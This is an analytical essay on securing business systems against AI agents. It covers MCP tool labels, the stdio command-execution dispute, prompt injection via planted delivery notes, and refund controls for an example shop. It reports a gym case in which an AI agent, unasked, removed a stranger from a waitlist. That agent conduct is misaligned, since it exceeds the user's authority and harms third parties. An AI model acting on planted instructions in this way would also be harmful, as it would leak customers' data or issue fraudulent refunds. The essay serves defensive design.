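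The server's author writes these labels, and nothing in the protocol compares them with what the tool does. Suppose the bookkeeping supplier installs somebody else's connector with a tool called "check refund status". The tool is labelled read-only but issues refunds. A host that trusts the label skips the confirmation that would have caught this. An honest author can cause the same problem by adding a feature and forgetting to change the label.

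MCP's designers saw this problem from the start. According to the project's March 2026 blog post on labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint, requiring clients to distrust hints by default, and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

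A client can reasonably trust an unknown server's "destructive" label more readily than its "read-only" label. Believing a false "destructive" label leads to one unnecessary confirmation, while believing a false "read-only" label could lead to the user losing data. MCP's defaults follow the same logic, since a client should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes and reach the outside world. According to the blog post, clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults, and most trust any server the user has installed.

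Even accurate labels don't reveal dangers that arise when an agent combines tools. An agent has what the writer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it can read private data, encounters untrusted text and can send messages out. At Larkfield, one tool might read customers' addresses, another might read delivery notes, and a third might send email. Together they would let a fraudster write a delivery note that tells the agent to email him the addresses. The tools may come from three servers that have no information about each other. Only the host has information about all the tools, so only the host can stop the email once the agent has read an untrusted note.

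GitHub and OpenAI have jointly proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, which would help hosts spot such combinations. But the maintainers recommend using labels for convenience and relying on firmer controls for safety. If the bookkeeping agent must not change orders, Larkfield can give it a database account without permission to change them, so the protection doesn't depend on the label.

### The dispute over starting local servers

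Besides remote servers, MCP supports local servers, which run on the same machine as the AI application. The application starts the server as a new program and exchanges messages with it directly through standard input and output (stdio). The application needs a command that identifies the program to start, so anyone who can change that command can make the machine run a different program.

In April 2026 the security company OX Security said MCP's design had a critical flaw. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argues that MCP's official software kits will run whatever command they receive, and that every product built on them inherits the danger. In some products a stranger could supply the command through a web form, and in others hidden instructions in something the AI read could change it. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* adds that a command that doesn't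 start a proper MCP server still runs before the user gets an error.

OX reported more than 150 million downloads of affected software, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The last figure is nearly 29 times the number of accessible servers, and OX gave no method in its announcement for getting from one to the other. The download count is a poor measure of the number of victims, because one developer or automated system can download the same package many times. A vulnerable installation is exploitable only if an outsider can influence the command.

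OX's practical results are better evidence. Its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms, and the company lists ten affected products that have entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Only three had a patch when OX compiled the list. Some professional developers clearly did not realise what they were exposing.

According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the design and called the behaviour "expected". OX also reports that Anthropic considered the design a secure default and held developers responsible for checking what reaches it. Other companies reportedly responded similarly. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a critical personal blog, quotes LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, as saying the application's author is responsible. It quotes the maker of the coding tool Cursor as replying that users must accept a change to the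 settings before it takes effect.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can already run code on the machine because somebody chose to run it, and that the software kits don't try to protect either side of the connection from the other. The policy warns that the stdio connection "is not a sandbox". A company that wants to isolate its local servers has to do so itself.

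OX wants the official kits to fix the problem. The kits could accept only commands from an approved list, or start only programs declared in advance in a manifest. OX counts more than 200 affected open-source projects. If each had a 95% chance of fixing the problem independently, about ten would still be exposed, and their users might not know. A change to the kits would spare each project from having to discover the danger separately. Projects would still have to install the new version, so the change wouldn't work "instantly", as OX claims it would, but installing an update is much easier than finding an unknown flaw.

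The opposing argument is that a launcher has to launch programs. Hirschberg (2026), chief technology officer of the security company ARMO, points out in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* that when a developer downloads a project and opens it in a common code editor, six kinds of settings file may run commands on the machine. Developers accept this power because they need it, and local MCP servers are often programs that they wrote themselves.

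OX's own findings also cast doubt on its remedies. Upsonic, one of the ten products OX examined, already had a list of approved commands, and OX got around it by giving those commands unexpected arguments. General-purpose commands that can start a legitimate server can usually start other programs too. A manifest is stricter, but somebody has to vouch for it, and OX placed a test version of a malicious server in nine of eleven MCP directories.

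Hirschberg is more convincing on whether launching a program is a flaw, but OX is more convincing on who should make mistakes less likely. A developer who lets strangers fill in a start-up command has made a mistake, but a predictable one now that ten products have had the same problem. The kits could refuse unfamiliar commands unless the developer deliberately allowed them. This would be slightly less convenient for developers of local tools, but a web company would at least have to notice the danger before exposing such commands to strangers.

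The maintainers have not gone that far. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic responded to OX's initial report by adding advice that stdio connectors "should be used with caution". The official list of changes in the July 2026 version includes no changes to how applications start local servers. The current security guide requires applications with one-click set-up to show the user the exact command, warn that it is potentially dangerous and wait for approval. It also recommends running local servers in a sandbox. These protections help a user who understands the command. They do less for a bookkeeper who clicks "accept" without understanding it, and nothing for the customers of a website where a stranger supplied the command.

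### Who can change the protocol

MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic had given the protocol away four months before OX's report described it as "created and maintained by Anthropic". MCP's maintainers make the technical decisions. Anyone can submit a written proposal, and under the Model Context Protocol's design principles a group of Core Maintainers accepts or rejects it. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* (Reyes, 2026) names David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky as the lead maintainers who steered the latest version. Soria Parra co-invented MCP at Anthropic, and Delimarsky works there. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is also a Core Maintainer. Anthropic's staff therefore still have a large say in the protocol.

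Interest groups discuss specific subjects and review proposals. One covers security, and another, on tool labels, includes people from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic. These companies know the problems well because they build both hosts and servers. They also bear much of the cost of any new requirement, so they have a reason to prefer a SHOULD to a MUST. A small shop can comment on a proposal but is unlikely to have an employee with time to follow the discussion.

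The maintainers have voluntarily taken on some responsibilities. They accept private reports of flaws in the specification and official kits, and try to coordinate repairs so that fixing one kit doesn't expose users of another. They have also promised to keep a feature working for at least twelve months after marking it for removal. This protects businesses from sudden breakage, but it can keep a weak feature in use, as with the old system of client registration.

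None of this is a contract with Larkfield, let alone with Ines. The maintainers publish the standard and the kits for anyone to use, and don't know who runs them. Software supply-chain rules determine whether an open-source body has legal duties it never agreed to. The companies that employ the maintainers have their own customers, so Anthropic may owe something to a business that pays for Claude, but that duty would come from selling Claude, not from writing MCP. Larkfield can report a weakness in the protocol and propose a fix, but it has no right to insist on one.

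## What the system owner can enforce whichever model connects

The owner of a business system can refuse a harmful request from any model, but only if the system has a rule against it and applies that rule when the request arrives. In 2026 an AI agent exposed a missing rule in an Australian gym's booking software, which checked who could make a reservation and who could join a waiting list, but not who could cancel somebody else's place.

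### A stranger's place in a gym class

Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked his AI agent to book his gym classes. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that can run on many models. Willison (2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of ABC News broke the story on 10 August. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reproduces the main messages.

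The agent found that it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that, as a test, it had removed the first person from the list, so Andrew was now third. He told it to undo the change, but the software wouldn't let one customer add another to the list. That person could rejoin only at the back, and apparently nobody told them what had happened. Andrew then had the agent write to the software company about the flaw.

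Accounts differ on whether the agent cancelled the stranger's place before or after Andrew asked to move up. According to The Next Web, ABC reported that the cancellation came first. Axios and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* put it after his request. The agent's message fits either version, because it shows only that the cancellation came before the reply. If the agent acted first, Andrew's request can't have prompted the cancellation. He did not approve removing anyone in either version.

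Commentators also disagreed about who was at fault. Security researcher Florian Roth blamed Andrew, who had asked for first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it. Lawrence Bonk of Engadget was more sympathetic to Andrew because AI companies routinely use bookings to demonstrate agents. Graham Barlow of TechRadar thought the gym's system should never have been so easy to break. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cyber security agency, focused on the agent. It cited the case as an example of unintended behaviour and warned that agents may find shortcuts that achieve an objective but conflict with what the user meant (ASD, 2026). Who would have to compensate the stranger is a separate and unsettled legal question.

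These views are compatible, because several parties could have prevented the cancellation, but some of their remedies cover more cases than others. Barlow now tells his agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. These instructions work if the model obeys them and every other customer remembers to write something similar. A check on cancellations would have protected the stranger from Andrew's agent, an agent on any other model, and a person with a simple script.

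The case offers a rough comparison of the same agent using the same booking system with and without a check. The agent could cancel a stranger's place but could not add the stranger back. The technical explanation comes from the agent itself, and the software company declined to discuss security matters with ABC, but the failed attempt to undo the damage supports the explanation.

The Next Web calls the missing cancellation check the entire vulnerability, but the agent had also exceeded the limit on advance bookings. The gym may have enforced that limit only in its app, not on its server. Customers who used the app normally would probably never have noticed either gap.

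Schneier concludes in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability in anything. The gym case alone can't prove that, but Andrew did find a security flaw without looking for one, while trying to avoid a chore.

### Controls that work for every model

After the gym incident, ASD advised software developers to scan for vulnerabilities and use appropriate authentication. Better authentication alone would not have saved the stranger's place. The software's refusals showed that it could already distinguish Andrew from other customers, but it didn't apply that distinction when he cancelled.

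When checking authorisation, the server should look up the record's owner in its own database. If the refund tool instead accepts a customer's name as an input, a misled model can supply the wrong name. For the same reason, Larkfield's support agent should get Ines's identity from her login, not from what she types in the chat.

Writing one such check is easy, but a system needs one for every action. Suppose a booking system offers 40 actions, and its developers have a 99% chance of getting each check right. If mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one check is faulty is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. An agent that tries many routes to a goal may find the gap.

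Developers can make forgotten checks less dangerous by having the system refuse every action that no rule allows. A developer who forgot the rule for cancellations would then have blocked every cancellation. Customers would have complained on the first day, and the company would have fixed the mistake before anyone lost a place.

The owner can also give each agent narrow scopes, which leaves fewer actions to check. Limits on amount and rate contain the damage from requests that pass every other check. Few gym members need to cancel ten bookings in a minute, so the software could pause an account that tries.

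Some damage is easy to reverse if the owner plans for it. The gym's software could have held a cancelled place for 15 minutes and emailed the person who had booked it a link to restore it. The stranger would have found out immediately, and nobody would have had to work out whether a person or an agent had cancelled. For actions that are hard to reverse, the owner can require an employee's approval. The owner has to name those actions in advance, because an agent left to decide when to ask for approval might not ask.

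Separate identities and logs help the system owner trace an action and respond to it afterwards. If an agent uses Andrew's login, the gym's records will show only that Andrew cancelled a booking. If the agent has its own identity, linked to Andrew's, the gym can see which program acted and block it without locking Andrew out.

Where these controls sit matters as much as how well they work. The Next Web describes Arcade, a start-up that raised $60 million in June to build a layer outside the agent that checks each request against the permissions of the agent's user. Such a layer protects a gym only if every request has to pass through it. If Andrew could have chosen whether to install it, the stranger's place would still have depended on his choice.

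### A refund tool, rule by rule

Larkfield can combine these controls in its refund tool. The figures below are invented for a shop whose typical order is €60, and a larger business would choose others. If several rules apply to a request, the tool enforces the strictest one.

| Refund request | What Larkfield's server does |
|---|---|
| Up to €100, to the original card, within 30 days of delivery | Accepts it and pays the next morning, unless the customer or an employee cancels first |
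| More than €100 and up to €500, to the original card | Waits for one employee to approve |
| More than €500, to the original card | Waits for two employees to approve |
| Any amount, more than 30 days after delivery | Waits for one employee to approve |
| Any amount that takes the customer's automatic refunds above €100 in 30 days | Waits for one employee to approve |
| Any amount, to a different card or account | Refuses it and directs the customer to an employee, who checks their identity |
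| More than the amount still refundable | Refuses it |
| Any amount, on another customer's order | Refuses it and alerts an employee after three attempts |
| Several orders in one request | Refuses it, because the tool accepts only one order at a time |

The server calculates the amount still refundable from its own records:

amount still refundable = amount paid − refunds already made − refunds waiting

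If Ines paid €60, has received €20 in refunds and has another €10 pending, she can request at most €30, because pending refunds have to count. Otherwise, before any refund had been paid, her assistant could send two €60 requests a moment apart and the server might accept both. The server therefore has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, so that it cannot accept another request in between.

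Agents also repeat requests by accident. If the connection fails after the server accepts a refund, an agent may treat the refund as failed and try again. Larkfield can require a unique number for each intended refund and return the original result if the same number arrives twice. The rule on the remaining amount would not catch a repeated partial refund, because two €20 refunds on a €60 order are within the limit even if Ines was due only one.

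These rules deal with most of the errors that could affect Ines's refund. Her request for €60 goes through, and she receives the money the next day. If a faulty connector changes the amount to €6,000, the server refuses because she paid only €60. If the model confuses her order with her neighbour's, the server refuses because the order isn't hers. Larkfield can make all of these decisions without knowing which model made the request.

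The running total stops a customer from avoiding approval by splitting a large refund. Someone who wants €600 back on one order could ask for twelve refunds of €50, each below the €100 threshold. The server would accept the first two and send the third to an employee.

A fraudster's hidden note could affect many customers at once, so Larkfield also needs a daily limit on automatic refunds across the whole shop. Suppose it normally makes about €1,500 of these refunds a day and sets the limit at €3,000. If a fraudster wrote a note instructing the support agent to refund €200,000 of recent orders to a new card, the server would refuse every request because of the card. If the fraudster specified the original cards, the server could accept at most €3,000 before sending the rest to employees, who would have until the next morning to cancel the refunds already accepted. Requests over the limit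 should wait for approval, because if they failed, a fraudster could use up the allowance and stop honest customers from getting refunds.

The table works for Larkfield's support agent and shoppers' own assistants, which should each act with one customer's rights at a time. The bookkeeping supplier's agent acts for no particular customer. Larkfield can let it propose corrections but require an employee to approve each one, whatever the amount.

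### What six national cyber agencies advise

In May 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* divides the risks into five kinds and gives an example of each. Larkfield's controls would help with all five, but with some more than others.

| Kind of risk | The agencies' example | What a system owner can do |
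|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker compromises a minor tool used by a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's broad access and approves payments | Give the agent access to fewer systems and limit payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up, and an attacker moves from it to agents that handle billing and refunds | Check permission on every request and separate the agents |
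| Behaviour | An insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clear the firewall logs, and it does both | Deny the agent permission to delete logs |
| Structural | Linked agents accept one another's false outputs, and one chooses a malicious tool | Limit what any of the agents can do in the owner's system |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered records hide which one caused it | Record which agent made each request and for whom |

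The owner has the most control over the first two. A purchasing agent without access to payments can't approve a payment, however badly its model behaves. Structural problems are harder to control because they can develop among agents the owner doesn't run, and the owner's server may receive only the final request.

Besides limiting an agent's initial access, the agencies recommend checking its identity and permissions on every request, with a central service deciding whether to allow it. Each important action should require credentials issued for that action, and temporary credentials should expire when the job is done. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. An organisation should keep a register of approved agents and deny access to all others.

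A register suits Larkfield's support agent and its bookkeeping supplier's agent, but it suits shoppers' assistants less well because Larkfield would have to approve each one before a customer could use it. Other recommendations depend on the agent's provider. The agencies want operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning and to require the agent to prove that it runs unmodified code. Larkfield can negotiate for both with its bookkeeping supplier, but it cannot inspect the reasoning of an assistant on a shopper's phone.

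The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Businesses that let agents edit production databases or send large payments are ignoring this advice. It is less clear whether Larkfield's refunds qualify. The agencies advise classifying actions by their likely impact, how probable an error is and whether anyone can reverse it. By that test, a €60 refund that goes to the original card and waits overnight is a reasonable task for an agent. Letting the same agent send any amount to any card would be much riskier.

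So the owner partly decides how risky a task is. This makes the advice more useful than a fixed list of permitted jobs. It also makes the advice easier to abuse, because a company can call a task low-risk after adding a limit that rarely applies. Larkfield should ask how much money it could lose before anyone noticed, and whether it could get that money back.

The guidance mainly addresses organisations that build or run agents. Larkfield can follow it for its own agent, but it can't make customers limit their agents to low-risk tasks. ASD gave individuals similar advice after the gym incident, and recommended that they review and approve what their agents do, especially when it might affect other people. Larkfield should design its system for customers who don't follow that advice. For example, it could let outside assistants request returns and track deliveries, but require customers to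 use its website themselves to change their address or payment card.

### Giving agents their own identities

If Ines gives an assistant her password, Larkfield may not know whether she or the assistant asked for a refund. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards and guidance that could help distinguish the two. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in early 2026, covers identity, security and how agents work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

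A separate NIST project deals with identity and authorisation in more detail. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed demonstrating how existing identity standards can work for agents. It appeared in February and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

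NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, draws on those responses. It argues that an agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against long-lived keys, because anyone who obtains one can use it and the key doesn't identify the user. Agents make this worse by carrying keys between many tools, and developers often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs.

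Most of the remedies in NIST's post come from ordinary identity management. One existing method requires a program to prove it holds a secret tied to its token, so a thief can't use the token without the secret. A second, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program ask for more specific permission than a general scope provides. Ines's assistant could request permission to refund up to €60 on order 4417, instead of permission to request refunds in general. Specifications still in development would pass the details of a permission along a chain of agents, so each agent can receive no more permission than the one before it.

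These methods let an owner write more precise rules, but someone still has to write them. If Larkfield lets every identified agent refund any order, its logs will show which agent caused a loss, but its permissions won't prevent one.

In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines to help organisations protect identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series that began in August. The project also plans an online resource hub and further publications.

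The project will mostly help Larkfield where it already has some control. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project as proposed does not aim to manage access by external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions may. That excludes many of the assistants shoppers might use. NIST acknowledges that businesses have little control over the identity of consumers' agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is exploring credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but that work is at an early stage.

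Until such credentials are common, Larkfield can't safely set stricter rules for agents than for people, because an assistant using Ines's password would get the rules for people. The checks on ownership, amount and destination should apply to everyone. Larkfield could still offer identified agents benefits such as higher rate limits, to give their providers a reason to identify them. NIST similarly argues that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

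### Where the owner's controls run out

Ines's assistant might cancel her order for a lamp that she still wants. The authorisation check would pass because she has the right to cancel her own order. The server could ask for confirmation, but the assistant might answer for her. Delaying the cancellation briefly and emailing Ines would give her a chance to notice. This would slow down Larkfield's cancellations, and it might pack a few lamps that customers really had cancelled.

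Dishonest requests can also pass Larkfield's rules. A customer who falsely reports a broken lamp each month could collect up to €100 every 30 days, or about €1,200 a year. The shop could ask for photographs or wait for the goods to come back, but honest customers would then have to do more for a small refund. Larkfield has to decide how much fraud it will tolerate, as it did before agents existed. It may decide differently now, because agents make it easy to file many claims from many accounts.

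The owner also doesn't have the instructions the user gave the assistant. This hardly mattered in the gym case, because the server only had to check whose place it was. It matters more when the record does belong to the user. If an assistant cancels five of Ines's orders in a minute, Larkfield can't tell whether she is moving abroad or the assistant has misunderstood her, so it can only pause the cancellations and ask her.

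Asking people for approval too often creates a different weakness. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people approve requests automatically to keep their work moving. Attackers exploit the same habit by sending repeated login prompts until a tired user accepts one. Suppose Larkfield receives 40 refund requests a day and an employee needs three minutes to review each properly. Reviewing all of them would take two hours, and most would be routine. If the rules send only six to an employee, the reviews take 18 minutes, and an unusual request is more likely to stand out.

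Fewer approvals help only if the reviewer has enough information. A reviewer who sees only "approve refund?" is likely to say yes quickly. A useful screen would show what the customer paid, where the money will go, any earlier refunds and which rule triggered the review. These facts should come from Larkfield's database, not from the agent, because a misled agent might describe a fraudulent refund convincingly. Larkfield could also occasionally add an obviously wrong request to the queue, with payment disabled, to check that reviewers are still reading the requests.

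Many small firms can't add any of these controls themselves. In the gym case, a software company supplied the booking system, and a typical gym can't add an authorisation check to a supplier's product. Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* advises gym operators to ask their suppliers about audit logs, rate limits, alerts for unusual activity and ways to reverse unauthorised changes. These are sensible questions, but an owner without technical staff may struggle to judge the answers.

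The gym could ask its supplier to create two test accounts and show that neither can read, change or cancel the other's bookings. The supplier should send the test requests directly to the server, because the app may hide a button for an action that the server still accepts. It should also repeat the test after changing the software. If the supplier refuses, the gym's remaining choices are to change supplier, switch off online cancellations if the product allows it, or accept the risk on behalf of its members.

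## Which party can prevent harm at the lowest cost

A gym can't add a check to its booking software, but the software's supplier can add one for every gym it serves. Under a principle from the economics of accident law, the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The Federalist Society's *best cost avoider*, a short explainer from an American legal association, traces the principle to Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents*. According to Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), Calabresi thought accident law should do justice and keep down the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them. For example, Larkfield could eliminate wrong refunds by never paying any refunds, but honest customers would lose more than the shop saved.

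The principle is easiest to apply when either of two parties could prevent the harm alone. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives the example of a loss of 100 that one party can prevent for 10 and another for 20. Only the party with the lower cost should act, because spending another 20 would prevent no further loss.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

The Hand formula tests whether a party should have taken a precaution at all. It comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

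B < P × L

Schäfer and Schönenberger apply the formula to each additional precaution, comparing its cost with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a check on who owns each order would cost Larkfield €1,000 a year and prevent ten wrong refunds of €60 each. (The figures for Larkfield in this section are illustrative.) The check would save €600, so Larkfield could reasonably do without it. If it prevented 100 wrong refunds, it would save €6,000, and Larkfield would be negligent to omit it. A check that also kept strangers from reading customers' addresses would be worth more, because L would include the harm to those customers.

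No single party knows all three numbers. The developer can estimate how often its model misbehaves in tests, while Larkfield knows what a wrong refund costs and what its programmer charges. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, argues that insurers can't price the risk from the model's identity alone, because the same model's losses vary with the customer, task and assets. The loss therefore depends heavily on the connected system.

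The party best able to weigh costs and benefits may not be the party best able to act on the result. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) notes that legal scholars have defined the cheapest avoider both ways. A gym, for example, may be able to switch off online cancellations in a minute but not know how likely an agent is to misuse them.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) measured when safeguards in the software around a model repay their running costs. On high-risk tasks, one fuller set of safeguards broke even with a minimal set-up if each wrongly approved result cost $0.27 and each success was worth $1. When a success was worth $20, the break-even cost rose to $1.84, because the safeguards also reduced the number of successes. A wrong €60 refund costs far more than either amount. But the paper counts only the cost of running the model, not integration,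 maintenance or human review, which are probably a small shop's main expenses.

### When both parties should act

Shavell warns that looking for one cheapest avoider can mislead, because in most accidents both sides can reduce the risk but neither can remove it. His numerical example has an injurer and a victim. In the table, the injurer is a vendor that supplies an agent, and the victim is Larkfield.

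| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Larkfield only | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| The vendor only | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6 | 11 |

If the vendor had to compensate Larkfield for every loss, even when Larkfield was careless, Larkfield would have no reason to spend 2 on care, and the total would be 13. If Larkfield bore every loss, the vendor would have no reason to spend 3 on care, and the total would be 14. The total can reach 11 only if each party stands to lose something by being careless. The law can achieve this by making the vendor pay unless Larkfield was careless. It can also make the vendor pay only when the vendor was careless, so that Larkfield bears the other losses and has a reason to prevent them.

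In this example, each party's care reduces the expected loss more when the other party is also careful. The vendor's care reduces it by 5 if Larkfield is careless and by 6 if Larkfield is careful. Safeguards that check the same request one after another usually reduce each other's benefit, because a good check leaves less for the others to catch.

### Three safeguards in a row

Suppose the model behind Larkfield's support agent lets through 2 in 100 harmful refund requests. A consent screen misses half of those, and Larkfield's ownership check misses 1 in 100 of the requests that get past the screen. If the three fail independently, the share of harmful requests that succeed is the product of their miss rates, or 1 in 10,000.

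| Safeguards | Calculation | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, consent screen and owner's check | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Weaker model, consent screen and owner's check | 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Original model and consent screen | 0.02 × 0.5 | 1 in 100 |
| Weaker model and consent screen | 0.20 × 0.5 | 1 in 10 |

Swapping in the weaker model makes a bad request ten times as likely to succeed, and removing the owner's check makes it a hundred times as likely. Because the failure rates multiply, cutting any one of them tenfold has the same effect. Larkfield might achieve this by testing its server more thoroughly. Achieving it at the consent screen would require persuading tired people to catch 95% of bad requests instead of half.

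The swap can also change which precautions are reasonable. If Larkfield receives 1,000 harmful requests a year and has no ownership check, about ten succeed with the original model and 100 with the weaker one. These are the two cases in the Hand formula example, so a €1,000 check that wasn't worth buying before the swap is well worth it afterward. Larkfield can reconsider the check when it swaps its own model, but it gets no warning when a shopper's assistant changes. It should therefore choose precautions that would be reasonable if the model were weak.

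The value of a better model depends just as much on the check. Switching back from the weaker model to the original would save Larkfield €5,400 a year without the check but only €54 with it. The developer's work still matters for shops without a check and for harms that an ownership check can't catch, such as an assistant cancelling an order its own user wanted.

**Shared causes of failure** make this multiplication too optimistic. The correct calculation uses the chance that each safeguard fails given that the earlier ones have already failed:

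P(all fail) = P(model fails) × P(screen fails, given that the model failed) × P(check fails, given that both failed)

Suppose that in 1 in 100 harmful requests, the agent supplies the wrong customer's name, the consent screen displays it, and the server trusts it, so all three safeguards fail together. If the other requests still succeed at the old rate of 1 in 10,000, the overall rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 100. This shared mistake removes almost all the benefit of the owner's check. Larkfield can avoid the mistake by having the server take the customer's identity from the login.

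The owner's miss rate of 1 in 100 may mean that one kind of action in a hundred has no working rule, because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time. An agent that finds that kind of action will get past the server on every attempt, even though the average miss rate is low.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) ran a similar calculation for an insurer's AI assistant, using illustrative miss rates. The model's own refusals let through 40% of malicious instructions typed by the user, and adding an input filter and an output filter cut this to 6%. The input filter had little effect on instructions hidden in retrieved documents because it did not scan those documents. No filter stopped a user from retrieving someone else's file, but a permission check on each document cut the success rate of such attempts from 100% to 2%. The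 input and output filters together also blocked 4.9% of legitimate requests.

Darapaneni and colleagues identify other ways that layers can fail together. The same attack may defeat both a model and the model that judges its output if the two come from the same family. Two filters may both miss an attack written in a language that neither handles well. Larkfield would therefore gain more from adding a database rule than from a second AI reviewer built on the same model as its support agent.

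### One fix, ten fixes or a million

The cheapest precaution for one firm may be expensive for society, because the total cost depends on how many times the fix must be made. If N models connect to K systems, the choice is between fixing N models and fixing K systems. Fixing the models costs less in total when N × m < K × s, where m is the cost of fixing one model and s is the cost of fixing one system.

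Larkfield has one database, so K is 1. If writing instructions and running tests cost it €800 per model, three models would cost €2,400 and four would cost €3,200. One ownership check costs €1,000 however many models connect. Larkfield also can't configure the models its shoppers use, so it can't use the model-side option for those.

Now suppose, again with invented figures and annual costs, that a society has ten model developers and a million small businesses that use software from 200 suppliers. Agents acting on other people's records cause €100 million of harm a year. A fix by the developers would prevent 90% of this harm, and a check in the business systems would prevent 99%.

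| Who makes the fix | Number of fixes | Cost of each | Total cost | Remaining harm | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | €0 | €100m | €100m |
| Model developers | 10 | €2m | €20m | €10m | €30m |
| Each business separately | 1,000,000 | €1,000 | €1,000m | €1m | €1,001m |
| Software suppliers | 200 | €50,000 | €10m | €1m | €11m |

A check that costs Larkfield little would be a poor investment if every business had to build its own. Having ten developers improve their models would cost far less than building a million separate checks. The separate checks would be cheaper only if there were fewer than 20,000 businesses.

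The comparison changes again once the suppliers can act, since each serves thousands of businesses. This suggests that companies that write business software should be required to build ownership checks, and that the gym should be required to choose a supplier whose software has them. A firm that writes its own system, as Larkfield may have done, also takes on the supplier's duty.

Once the suppliers had acted, the developers' fix would cost another €20 million to prevent only €0.9 million of harm. The developers' work still has some value, because training a model not to look for shortcuts also prevents harms that no ownership check covers. But developers have to repeat some of the work for every new model, while an authorisation rule needs attention mainly when the business software changes.

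A protocol fix appears to cost the least because the designers write it once, but every host and server still has to install it. It also works only for rules that software can enforce. For example, the protocol can make a server reject a token issued for another shop, but it can't establish who a particular order belongs to.

### Why parties leave the work to each other

Even when everyone knows which precaution is cheapest, the party that could take it may gain little from it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which builds on work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, distinguishes three ways in which separate efforts can protect a system. With **total effort**, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when several people build one wall. With the **weakest link**, safety depends on the lowest point of the wall. With the **best shot**, safety depends on the highest of a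 city's several walls.

When several safeguards check the same request in turn, safety depends roughly on their total effort, because improving any of them helps. If one is much better than the rest, safety depends mostly on that one, which is close to the "best shot" case. But each assistant that a customer brings is a separate way into the shop. If the server checks nothing, a fraudster can pick the least protected assistant, so safety depends on the weakest link.

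In Varian's model of total effort, the party with the most to gain for each euro it spends does all the work, and the others free ride. That party considers only its own losses, so it does too little. It also may not be the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A developer might be able to prevent a wrong refund for half of what Larkfield would spend, but if the refund costs Larkfield €60 and the developer only €1 of goodwill, Larkfield will do the work.

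The order in which the parties act can make this worse. Developers release a model before owners decide how to protect their systems from it. Varian finds that a system is never safer, and may be less safe, when one party chooses first than when both choose at the same time, because the first party can do little and leave the rest to the other.

In a weakest-link system, the party with the least to gain per euro spent sets the level of safety, and the other providers get no benefit from being more careful than that party. Adding parties with different costs makes a total-effort system more reliable, because one of them may do the work more cheaply, but it makes a weakest-link system less reliable. If each assistant has a 5% chance of being badly protected, the chance that at least one is badly protected is 14% with three assistants and 79% with thirty. Larkfield's ownership check removes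 much of this danger because a fraudster has to get past it whichever assistant he chooses.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) tested these predictions on people. The results strongly confirmed the theory in all three cases when participants chose one after another, but only partly supported it when they chose simultaneously. Laboratory games leave out reputation and contracts, which give AI companies more reasons to be careful.

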